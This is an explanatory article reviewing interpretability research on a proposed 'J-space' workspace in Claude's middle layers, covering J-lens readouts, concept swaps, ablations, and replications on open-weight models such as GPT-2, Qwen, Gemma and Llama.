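The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it changes roughly in proportion to the mixture, so an input that is 30 per cent France and 70 per cent Japan would have a share of about 0.3. From about 38 per cent depth, the share stays close to 0 until α reaches a threshold, then jumps to nearly 1. If the threshold for that sentence were at an even mixture, the same input would look almost the same as plain "Japan" at these layers.

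An average response halfway between the two countries might mean that every sentence gives a share of about 0.5, or that half the sentences give 0 and half give 1. Gurnee and colleagues therefore took the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries and looked at the sentences individually. Most shares were near 0.5 in early layers, but near 0 or 1 by halfway through the middle band. The input was equally ambiguous each time, so the surrounding sentence must have determined which country the response favored.

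The J-lens gives a consistent result. When the input is unambiguous, a country's name appears in the readout a few layers into the model. For the most ambiguous mixtures, it does not appear until 38 per cent depth. The researchers also split each activation into the part along the two countries' J-lens vectors and the remainder left after removing the 16 strongest J-lens vectors. The J-lens part switched more sharply and at a shallower depth. About halfway through the model, it had already separated into two groups, while many of the remainders were still near 0.5. But the remainder also switches eventually, so a sharp response is not unique to the J-space.

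The change is also more gradual than a boundary at 38 per cent suggests. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α must increase to move the share from 10 to 90 per cent. The required increase falls steeply between about 21 and 42 per cent depth, so the switch is already becoming sharper before the middle band begins. The experiment supports a real transition in this part of the model, but it doesn't place the boundary at a single layer.

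The switch could also have a more ordinary explanation. Claude never encounters a mixture of two embeddings during training. A network that pulled unfamiliar inputs toward the nearest familiar word would produce much the same curves, whether or not a workspace came next. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle layers respond to gradual changes in the input with long stable stretches and sharp jumps. All the words in the Claude experiment were names of countries, which were unusually easy to manipulate with the J-lens in other experiments. Sharpness alone does not establish that the switch is the same kind of event as ignition in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this sort because the first draft they read did not contain one.

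The network's weights also provide evidence of a change near 38 per cent, again without a lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured how unevenly the next layer's attention heads respond to the directions in which individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream. A high score means that certain heads are set up to receive what those neurons write. At the start of the middle band, the score rises moderately above the level for random directions, then soon falls back.

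### How much the middle band holds

There are so many J-lens vectors that a few of them will partly fit any activation by chance. To estimate how many are really present, Gurnee and colleagues added vectors one at a time to a reconstruction of the activation. They stopped when the next vector improved the fit less than a vector chosen from an equally large set of random directions would have. This count is near zero in the first third of the model and rises to a plateau of about 25 in the middle band, though it varies with the text. Together, these vectors never explain more than 10 per cent of the activation's variance beyond what the random directions explain.

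A sparse autoencoder provides some evidence of what the rest contains. It is a second network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of recurring features. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to each feature's direction and used excess kurtosis to judge whether the direction corresponded clearly to a few words. After they excluded features that mainly trigger the next token, at most about 15 per cent of the dictionary passed. One feature that passed is active for numerical limits, in phrases such as "strictly positive", and its top words are versions of "limit" in several languages. Low-scoring features tend to handle bookkeeping, such as the variable in a countdown loop or the first digit of a page range in a citation.

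Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the capacity as a few dozen concepts. But 25 vectors may represent fewer than 25 concepts, because several may express the same idea. Dehaene and Naccache make this point when comparing the figure with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the count could also be too low, because concepts without a single-token name have no J-lens vector and would be left out.

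Gurnee and colleagues addressed the first problem by having Claude read lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the list's words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one layer of the middle band. When the words were unrelated, the count was about six of those read so far. It stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out. At a single layer, 79 per cent of the way through the model, only one or two words ranked in the top 25. The count for the whole band is higher, evidently because different layers hold different words.

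Lists from one category gave a very different result. After Claude had read only "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Within the first few items, nearly all 80 words of the category had appeared somewhere in the band, including words that Claude had not yet read and so could not have been remembering. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category, and that the J-lens shows this as many of the category's member words. The count of nearly 80 also depends on combining layers, since the readout at any one layer is limited to the top 25 words.

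When the category of words in a list changes, the old category soon leaves the readout. In a list of eight animals followed by colours, colour words dominated the readout after the first colour. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, individual words stayed in the readout long after Claude had read them, so the old words disappeared because the category changed, not because time had passed.

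A further experiment tested whether two tasks compete for space. Claude copied a sentence while instructed to concentrate on two things at once. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, showed little sign of competing. At tokens where one was in the lens's top ten, the other was too 46 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent in a control that combined readouts from separate prompts. When the second task was to work out 3² − 2, the concept and the answer appeared together only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in the control. These two tasks mostly occupied different tokens of the copied sentence.

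Taking turns did not reduce the overall success rate much. The answer to the sum still reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the sum was the only task. The J-space therefore has a limit, but that limit depends on what the model is doing. Six unrelated words, a whole category and one calculation place different demands on it, and a single number such as 25 does not show this.

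### Which components read and relay the J-space

A workspace needs a small capacity, and its contents must be available to many parts of the model. In a transformer, later layers can read information at the same token position, and attention heads can carry it to later positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for special treatment of J-lens vectors in both routes.

For the first, they fed a single direction v into the MLP of the next layer and compared the size of the output with the typical output for random directions u:

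gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median ‖MLP(u)‖

The gain of J-lens vectors is about 1 in the early band, rises to about 10 in the middle band and falls again near the output. The directions in which MLP neurons write have a gain near 1 throughout. Gurnee and colleagues describe the measure as a first approximation. It is artificial because it feeds in one direction by itself, while in normal use the rest of the activation also affects how an MLP responds.

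Individual neurons show a similar preference. Gurnee and colleagues sorted sparse-autoencoder features into six equal groups by how clearly they pointed at words, then found the feature that best matched what each neuron reads. With no preference, the features in each group would match about 17 per cent of the neurons. Early in the middle band, the group that pointed most clearly at words matched up to 42 per cent, while the bottom half of features matched only 6 per cent. For what neurons write, the preference was strongest late in the band. This is consistent with many neurons using concepts as soon as they form, and with writing to the J-space becoming more common closer to the output. Anthropic puts the difference in connections between J-space and ordinary patterns at about a hundredfold in some parts of the network.

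These figures depend on the J-lens more than they appear to. The lens selects directions that have a large average effect on the output, and a direction can hardly have that effect unless later components respond to it. Butlin and colleagues therefore argue that unusually wide influence doesn't show that the vectors belong to one system, since each might have a strong effect through a separate route. The autoencoder features partly answer this objection, because the method that finds them doesn't select for effects on the output, but the researchers still used the J-lens to sort them. In the early part of the middle band, the top group of features had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

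Attention heads provide evidence of a shared route. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors and how faithfully it copies them. A faithful head that receives the "spider" vector writes something closer to "spider" than to any other word. They subtracted the score for random directions to rule out heads that copy everything. They then chose the 1 per cent of middle-band heads that scored highest on both measures and called them broadcast heads. Most are in the first half of the band.

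As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which changed their directions but kept the angles between them. The best heads for the rotated set scored much lower on both measures. Butlin and colleagues still find this inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head could get a good average by relaying part of the J-space, or by copying all of it imperfectly.

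With the broadcast heads switched off, 67 per cent of the top 25 words in the lens stayed in the top 25 at the worst-affected layers in the middle of the band. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left 86 per cent. Ordinary text prediction changed little, with a different most likely next token at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

Removing the broadcast heads had a much larger effect on reports. The experimenters told Claude that a thought might have been implanted in its activations, added one J-lens vector while it was reading the user's message, and then checked whether its reply named the concept. Claude named it at a rate of 0.54 with all its heads and 0.09 without the broadcast heads. Removing random heads did not lower the rate. Because the vector was added in the user's message and the report came later, attention had to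 carry the information between them. The broadcast heads, which are the 1 per cent of heads that best copy J-lens vectors, seem to carry most of it.

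## Tests of whether Claude uses what can be read in its middle layers

Besides asking Claude to name an implanted thought, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it uses its J-space in more ordinary tasks, such as answering questions, doing arithmetic, writing verse and continuing a passage. Most of these tests are lens-coordinate swaps, and most of the results are again for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Swapping spider for ant

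Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. Claude may first identify the animal and then use that to find the number of legs. Or it may have learned to connect web-spinning directly with the number eight, in which case nothing later would depend on "spider".

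A lens-coordinate swap can test whether Claude uses "spider" to reach its answer or whether "spider" is only a by-product. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" at every token position, leaving in place whatever else the activations held about webs and legs. If "spider" were a by-product, Claude should still have answered "8". It answered "6", the number of legs on an ant. General damage to the activations might also have produced a wrong number, but there is no particular reason it would have been 6.

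Similar swaps worked on quite different tasks:

- Rhyme: after the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. With "light" in its place, the line ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" comes before the rhyme, so the planned word had affected an earlier one.
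- Translation: asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answered 大 ("big"), and its middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing these with "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long").
- Choice: Claude read that its last choice was A and that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and had to repeat or switch by replying with a single letter. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strong in the readout. Exchanging the strategies changed A to B and B to A.

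The researchers measured the success rate on 50 two-hop questions, in which one fact leads to another, as "spider" leads to "eight". They replaced each intermediate step with a random concept of the same kind and counted a success only if the matching new answer became Claude's top prediction. This happened in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens may account for some failures, since Claude's representation of a concept need not match the vector for any one token.

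### Could the intermediate step already contain the answer?

If the J-lens vectors for the intermediate concept "spider" and the answer "8" overlap, swapping "spider" for "ant" would also replace some "8" with "6", and the result would not be evidence of a two-step calculation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the intermediate swap worked only because it also changed the answer's vector, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that Claude uses the intermediate concept before it has worked out the answer.

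Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, considers a subtler alternative, in which the model has no separate step for the intermediate answer. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" and, in parallel, a "capital city" direction from the question, and the two could add up to "Paris". Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. Nanda thinks the depth comparison counts against this alternative as well. If "France" and "Paris" mattered only through a shared Frenchness, swapping either should work about equally well at a given layer, but in Claude's middle layers swapping the intermediate answer worked much better than swapping the final one.

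Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia got a different result when they repeated the two-hop test on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda attributes this to Qwen managing only easy questions, with pairs like France and Paris that really are related in this additive way. A successful swap alone therefore doesn't establish two-step reasoning, and the depth comparison has to be repeated for each model.

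### A sum with two hidden steps

Arithmetic is a stricter test because the order of the steps is known. Opus 4.5 correctly completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, without writing down 21 or 42. In the J-lens readout at the last token, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent through about the first third of the model. They rise together early in the middle band, then separate in the order of the calculation.

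Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths without using the J-lens. They averaged Claude's activations over many prompts in which the first result was 21 and over others in which it was a different number, then added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single layer. Replacing 21 with 30, for instance, should change the answer from 49 to 67. They repeated this at each layer and for each of the three values.

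| Value | Where it reaches the top of the J-lens readout | Where changing it changes the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 | about 71% depth | about 71% |
| 42 | about 79% | about 79% |
| 49 | final layers | last few layers |

Changing the 21 had no effect at earlier or later layers. The first two depths are only two sampled layers apart, so the steps may overlap more than the table suggests. Nanda also notes this, but finds the result especially convincing because two different methods identify the same layers. The attempt to replicate the result on Qwen failed, which Nanda attributes to either a weaker model or experimenter error.

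Lens-coordinate swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show how the steps connect. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) the top prediction, while replacing 21 with 63 gave 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Because 63 led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, the swaps can't have worked just by making Claude more likely to say "63". The readout also contained "doubled", as if Claude had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

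Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect. The first addition apparently takes place outside the J-space, and only its result enters. Swapping the 7 raised the probability of the new answer but didn't make it the top prediction. So some of the calculation happens outside the J-space even in this example, which is one of the best for the workspace account.

### The J-space part of a concept and the rest

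A successful swap shows that a J-lens vector can change the answer, but another representation of the same concept might work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the J-lens, split each into a J-space component and a remainder, and tried the two parts separately.

The researchers first tested verbal report this way. They asked Claude to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When asked for a sport, Claude said "Soccer", which was already in the readout, and after a swap it said "Rugby". This is unsurprising, since report is partly built into the J-lens. For the harder test, the researchers recorded Claude's activations just before it answered requests such as "Tell me about soccer", and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They defined the J-space component as the best reconstruction of the difference from 16 J-lens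 vectors, and it typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

The reasoning test used activations averaged over prompts that hinted at the same intermediate concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. It covered 90 two-hop questions and used 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in the top five | Reasoning: new answer in first place |
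| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

Changing the remainder might affect reasoning indirectly, by leading later layers to work out the new concept again and write it into the J-space. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values blocks this route and removes most of the remainder's effect on reasoning, as the last row shows.

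In the report test, the researchers scaled every change to the same size. A component with 6 or 7 per cent of the variance has only about a quarter of the full vector's length, so they added much more of it than is normally present in Claude. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space directions are unusually effective for their size, but not that the small amount normally present produces the whole effect. Blocking re-entry also has a limitation, because it keeps the original concept in the J-space while the remainder carries a different one. The result shows that the J-space has more influence when the two conflict, but not what the remainder could do without a competing concept in the J-space.

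### Thinking about something on request

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a simpler version of the copying task that tested competition for space, giving Claude only one thing to concentrate on while it copied. In one trial, Claude copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the readout in the middle of "crookedly" contained "orange", "thinking" and "imagery". When Claude was asked to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". In both cases, the readout at the last layers switched to the end of "crookedly", and Claude copied the sentence without mentioning fruit or numbers.

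The target concept almost never appeared in the readout when the prompt did not mention the side topic. In the concept and arithmetic tasks, just naming the target put it in the readout on most trials, and asking Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about the target left it at about the same level as just naming it. Only telling Claude that the target was irrelevant to the task brought it well below that level. So Claude can reduce a concept's presence, but the evidence that it can deliberately bring one to mind is weaker than the citrus example suggests.

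Another control gives better evidence that instructions affect the J-space in particular. When the researchers showed Claude JavaScript and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose sharply in the readout. They also built a detector for real Python code from Claude's activations and removed the detector's J-space component. Real Python code moved this detector, but the instruction barely did. Across four kinds of property, each with 24 test items, real examples moved such detectors by three to six standard deviations, and instructions moved them by about one at most. Claude apparently added the label "Python" without changing how it represented the code itself.

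### One concept, many questions

Gurnee and colleagues tested flexible reuse by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for different facts about France. The same swap changed the answer to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic adds that it changed the answer for the currency to the yuan.

The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 swaps per question. The new answer ranked first in 76 of the 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

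Success rates differed widely between categories. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Swaps with months sometimes succeeded, and those with animals rarely did. Outside the country questions, only 34 of 144 swaps succeeded. Because the France and China example shows what the J-space can do at its best, it is a poor guide to how often one J-lens vector serves many purposes.

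Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present before the swap, which the researchers measured as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the concept's J-lens vector. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words, so swaps of number words had little to exchange. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for words such as "three". The sum above fits the first explanation to some extent, since swapping the 4 and 17 given in the prompt did nothing, while swapping the calculated 21 and 42 worked. But the J-lens would also miss the operands if their representations didn't match its vectors, so the second explanation remains possible.

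### Naming a language and writing in it

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether routine work bypasses the J-space by using tasks that depend on the same information but use it in different ways. They showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

When asked which language the passage was in, Claude now said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour". But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, its answers to direct and indirect questions about the language changed on nearly every trial, while its continuations and its detection of foreign sentences hardly changed. The language's name appeared in the readout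 about equally often in all the tasks, so a concept can be readable without the current task depending on it.

The swap covered only the question, so Claude could still get the language from the untouched passage when continuing it. The result shows that Claude doesn't need the altered concept at the question's positions to continue the passage, but J-space content in the passage itself may still play a role.

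An experiment on line length partly fills this gap because the swap covered every position. Claude read text broken into lines of similar length and either continued it, gave the length of a line, or gave the first letter of that number. In one case it correctly answered "46" and "F", and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed these answers to "65" and "S". When Claude continued the text, it broke the line in about the right place, and the swap made no difference. Across 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the readout during continuation and most common when Claude needed the first letter. The swap therefore had almost nothing to act on during continuation, so the more useful evidence is that Claude kept track of the line length without putting a number in the J-space.

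It is easy to call such tasks automatic after seeing the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *No Space Like J-Space*, notes that the paper by Gurnee and colleagues defines "automatic" only as what can proceed without the J-space. Under that definition, no result could contradict the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given task will need it.

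Claude seems to use the same concept in the earlier layers of the middle band to decide what to say and in the later ones to produce the word. In 63 tests, Claude read a description that implied something, such as a trip to the Louvre for France, and was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 38 and 54 per cent depth hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to name a different country. Removing the vector between 75 and 92 per cent depth made "France" less likely under both instructions.

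### Removing the J-space

These experiments all target particular concepts. For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token position across a range of layers. They spared the vectors for Claude's ten most likely next tokens, because removing those would have directly stopped Claude from giving its answer. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers. Under the heavy version, accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while next-token predictions changed much less at most positions in ordinary text.

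The researchers then ran 14 tasks, with these results under heavy ablation:

- Little or no loss: multiple-choice exam questions, picking an answer out of a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and finding the odd one out.
- Well below the score of an intact Haiku 4.5: two-hop reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions, summaries, translation and sonnets.
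- Mathematical word problems: a much smaller loss when Claude wrote out its reasoning than when it gave the answer directly.

Written reasoning probably helps because it gives Claude another place to keep intermediate results. Once Claude has written "42", later positions can attend to that token, and Claude only has to add 7. When Claude answers directly, it has to carry every intermediate result inside the network. This is consistent with the swaps on the sum, where 21 and 42 affected the answer although Claude never wrote them.

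Other parts of the pattern are harder to interpret. Nearly all the tasks that survived the ablation require Claude to choose from options, classify something or copy a phrase, whereas most of those that failed require it to produce new text. The researchers spared only likely next tokens, so the ablation could also remove content that Claude was about to write a few words later. That would harm a translation or a sonnet even if neither needed much reasoning. Trivia questions don't fit a simple split between recall and reasoning, because many ask for a single fact. The two-hop and arithmetic results are better evidence of silent reasoning, because a swap there should produce a particular new answer, not just a lower score.

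A milder ablation, limited to layers between 38 and 54 per cent of the model's depth, made Claude's accounts of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, though still coherent. Changes of equal size in other directions had little effect. Claude's descriptions of other people's experiences, such as someone waiting by the phone for bad news, became flatter in the same way. Because the ablation affects language that Claude uses to describe anyone's experience, the result is poor evidence about whether Claude has experiences.

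### A face, some code and a protein

Three of the example prompts contain something other than ordinary prose. Anthropic describes one as the recognition of an image, and the paper's introduction mentions an image of a face. The appendix calls the same prompt an ASCII face, a picture made of keyboard characters, with one row for the eyes. Claude received it as text tokens rather than pixels.

Another prompt was code with a bug, a loop that deletes entries from a dictionary while iterating over it. "ERROR" appeared in the readout although the prompt didn't point out the bug. The third prompt was the amino-acid sequence of a green fluorescent protein, written as letters. The J-lens showed words for the protein's biological function, while the tuned lens showed mostly predictions of the next letter and the logit lens showed mostly noise.

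These readouts show that Claude can form a nameable concept from input with few or no ordinary words. That is some evidence against the idea that its middle layers hold words only because it has just read words. But its training text would have included code, protein sequences and character drawings along with descriptions of them. None of the three examples included a swap, so they don't show whether Claude used the concepts.

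These tests provide almost no evidence about vision or hearing, because none of their prompts involved an encoder, the component that turns pixels or sound into vectors for the model. Dehaene and Naccache proposed a more direct test, in which a model sees an image at gradually increasing contrast and researchers check whether its J-space responds suddenly while earlier layers respond in proportion. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment in response, but it used mixtures of country names instead of images. Swaps can work with real images, however. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that changing the country concept inside a vision-language model changed its answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", even though the picture of the Canadian flag stayed the same.

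## Layer bands in other text models: open-weight, looped and purpose-built

Nearly all the evidence for a J-space so far comes from Claude, whose weights are not public. But Anthropic released code for fitting the lens. Neuronpedia also added ten models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families to *Jacobian Lens*, its web page for browsing readouts, soon after the page launched. Other researchers have since looked for a middle band in models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

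### GPT-2 and small Qwen3 models

An independent researcher ran a preregistered replication on five small models, using a desktop computer and free cloud sessions. Two were versions of GPT-2, from 2019. The others were Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, both tuned to follow instructions, and the base version of the larger one, which had no training beyond next-token prediction. The researcher fitted a lens to each model on the same 100 documents, took the middle third of the network as the band, and set thresholds for four tests before collecting most of the data:

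- Report: the word that a model is about to name appears in the band before the model says it.
- Readability: when the model answers a two-hop question correctly, the unspoken intermediate concept appears in the band.
- Swap: exchanging that concept for another changes the answer to match.
- Concentration: more of the activations' variance lies along the lens's main directions than chance would give.

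| Result | GPT-2 124M | GPT-2 355M | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-hop questions correct, of 90 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| Intermediate concept readable | 5 of 7 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 26 of 37 |
| New answer in first place after swap | 0 of 7 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 18 of 37 |
| Concentration relative to chance | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.97 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
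| Valid report readable beforehand, of 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The swap and concentration tests gave different results for the two families. On the Qwen3 models, 32 of 73 swaps produced the expected answer. On GPT-2, none of 22 did, even though the intermediate concept was readable in 13 of them. Ability doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen3 model answered fewer questions correctly than the larger GPT-2. Nor does instruction tuning, because swaps also worked on the base model. The base model's success rate was higher, at 49 against 39 per cent, but with this many questions the difference doesn't mean much. GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in training data, architecture and tokenizer, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. The success rates also come from different sets of questions, because no question was answered correctly by all five models.

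The report test failed almost everywhere. This is surprising in models where swaps work, because report is the property most nearly built into the J-lens. These small Qwen3 models have at most part of Claude's profile.

The zero for GPT-2 could mean that the model has no workspace, or that its J-lens vectors don't match the directions it uses for concepts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the second possibility. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. That alone is weak evidence, because the J-lens is also the worst lens for this purpose in Claude. But it did no better on the following five tokens, which it should be helped to detect by averaging over later positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens scored these tokens 8 to 9 nats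 below the logit lens, giving them probabilities thousands of times lower.

In GPT-2 medium, the gap on the later tokens was only 5 to 7 nats, smaller than in the small model, although the post takes its results on this model as a sign that the J-lens gets worse with scale. The post fitted the lens on at most 150 texts, but ten were enough for useful readouts in Claude, so a shortage of data is probably not the main problem.

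If the lens vectors are wrong, a swap would fail whether or not GPT-2 reasons through an intermediate step. Testing with directions computed from GPT-2's own activations, like those Anthropic used to check the steps of Claude's arithmetic, would show whether a failed swap is due to wrong vectors or the lack of an intermediate step.

### Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2

*JLence*, an open reimplementation of the method, covers somewhat larger models, namely Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion. In the models it profiles, the J-lens's top word almost never matches the model's next token in the early layers. The match rate rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps at the end, as in Claude. At layer 19 of 28 in the 7-billion Qwen model, the J-lens matched the next token 10.7 per cent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 per cent. In the 1.5-billion model,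 the logit lens did at least as well as the J-lens in the middle layers.

The intermediate step, France, also appears in the readouts for a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9b, "Paris" reached the top of the J-lens readout at layer 25 of 42, with "France" just below it. "Paris" reached the top of the logit lens six layers later. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" was already on top at layer 6 of 28 (21 per cent depth).

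Swapping "France" for "China" changed the models' answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, as it had in Claude. To check that the swap affected only France, *JLence* applied it to a question about Germany's capital. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.5 per cent. In Gemma-2-9b it rose to 72 per cent, so the edit apparently replaced something like "European country" rather than just France. A swap can therefore succeed even when the J-lens vector represents something broader than the word attached to it.

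Selectivity did not reproduce in any of the models tested for it. Removing a fixed set of 40 J-lens directions from Gemma-2-9b lowered its reasoning score by 35.6 per cent, but removing a matching set of random directions lowered it by 31.8 per cent. On routine tasks, removing the random set lowered the score by 42.9 per cent, compared with 17.4 per cent for the J-lens set. In the Qwen2.5 models, removing the strongest directions at each position instead of a fixed set, which is closer to Anthropic's procedure, did not selectively harm reasoning either. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the models named, but unlike Claude, they also switched to French when continuing the Spanish passage.

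*JLence* attributes this to model size, suggesting that models of up to 9 billion parameters use their J-lens directions for everything. That is possible, but *JLence* also selected the directions to ablate differently from Anthropic, and a less precise ablation would tend to give less selective results.

### Where the middle band begins

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give explicit layer boundaries for five models. They needed a range of layers for testing a new readout method, and they fixed it before the tests so that the choice could not favour their results. Like Anthropic, they looked at CKA between the J-lens vectors of different layers, along with persistence, effective dimension and next-token accuracy. They placed the start after the rapid changes of the first layers and the end before the readout turns into a next-token prediction. They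 gave kurtosis less weight because a few high scores in early layers can reflect just the current token. In Llama-3.1-8B, kurtosis spikes before the top words begin to persist.

| Model | Layers in the band | Start (depth) | End (depth) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–29 of 32 | 12.5% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6–44 of 48 | 12.5% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6–37 of 40 | 15% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8–59 of 64 | 12.5% | 92% |
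| Llama-3.3-70B | 34–75 of 80 | 42.5% | 94% |

All five bands end within about two percentage points of Claude's, which ends at 92 per cent of depth. But in four of the models the band starts at 12.5 to 15 per cent and covers more than three quarters of the network, while Claude's starts at 38 per cent.

Some of this difference probably comes from the models themselves, since the same criteria put the start at 12.5 per cent in the smaller Llama and 42.5 per cent in the larger one. Size may be the reason, but the table has only one model above 27 billion parameters, and among the other four the start hardly changes as size increases.

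The criteria also matter a great deal, as a second analysis of Qwen3.6-27B shows. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used this model as a baseline and placed the start of useful content at layers 20 to 23, or 31 to 36 per cent of depth, which is close to Claude's figure. For their interventions they used layers 24 to 48. (The end of that range isn't a rival to the boundary at 92 per cent, because unspoken concepts remained readable above it.)

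Wang and Reid counted a concept as present only if its weight in a sparse reconstruction reached 5 per cent of the activation's length. With no minimum weight, the reconstruction included some J-lens vectors at every depth, and the early layers no longer appeared to lack concepts. The start of the band therefore depends on the threshold.

Most of the gap between Qwen3.6-27B and Claude seems to come from the criteria used to define the band. Gong and colleagues start the band where the arrangement of the lens vectors stabilizes, and strong unspoken concepts appear about a dozen layers later. Anthropic puts the boundary where several statistics, including kurtosis, rise together. The difference between the two Llamas is harder to explain by criteria, although both groups chose boundaries by looking at curves instead of applying a numerical rule. The late boundary is more consistent across models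 than the early one.

### Reading concepts of several tokens

Gong and colleagues wanted to test Concept Lens, a method for reading out concepts longer than one token, which the J-lens can't do. To answer one of their prompts, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because the sum would be the same for "hole black".

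Concept Lens first treats the J-lens's top tokens as possible beginnings of phrases. The experimenters give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, such as "black", and the model completes the phrase. This produces a list of candidate phrases, which might include "black hole".

Each candidate then needs a direction of its own. The experimenters ask the model to remember the candidate and follow this with the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They record the activations during that sentence. Only the candidate varies from one run to the next, so whatever distinguishes these activations from the average must come from it. For a candidate C, the vector is

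v_C = Σ_t α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

where h_t(C) is the activation at position t of the unrelated sentence, μ_t is the average for that position, and the weights α_t add up to 1. Gong and colleagues set the weights using 300 words that have a single token and so already have J-lens vectors. To read a different layer, they look for the vector there that has the same average effect on the model's output. Finally, they rank the candidates together with all the ordinary tokens by how well each matches the activation under study.

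To check the vectors, they split each of 500 other single-token words in two, so that the model received "airport" as "air" and "port". The resulting vector was closest to the J-lens vector of the whole word in 98.0 to 99.8 per cent of cases. The average of the two fragments' vectors was closest in at most 66.8 per cent.

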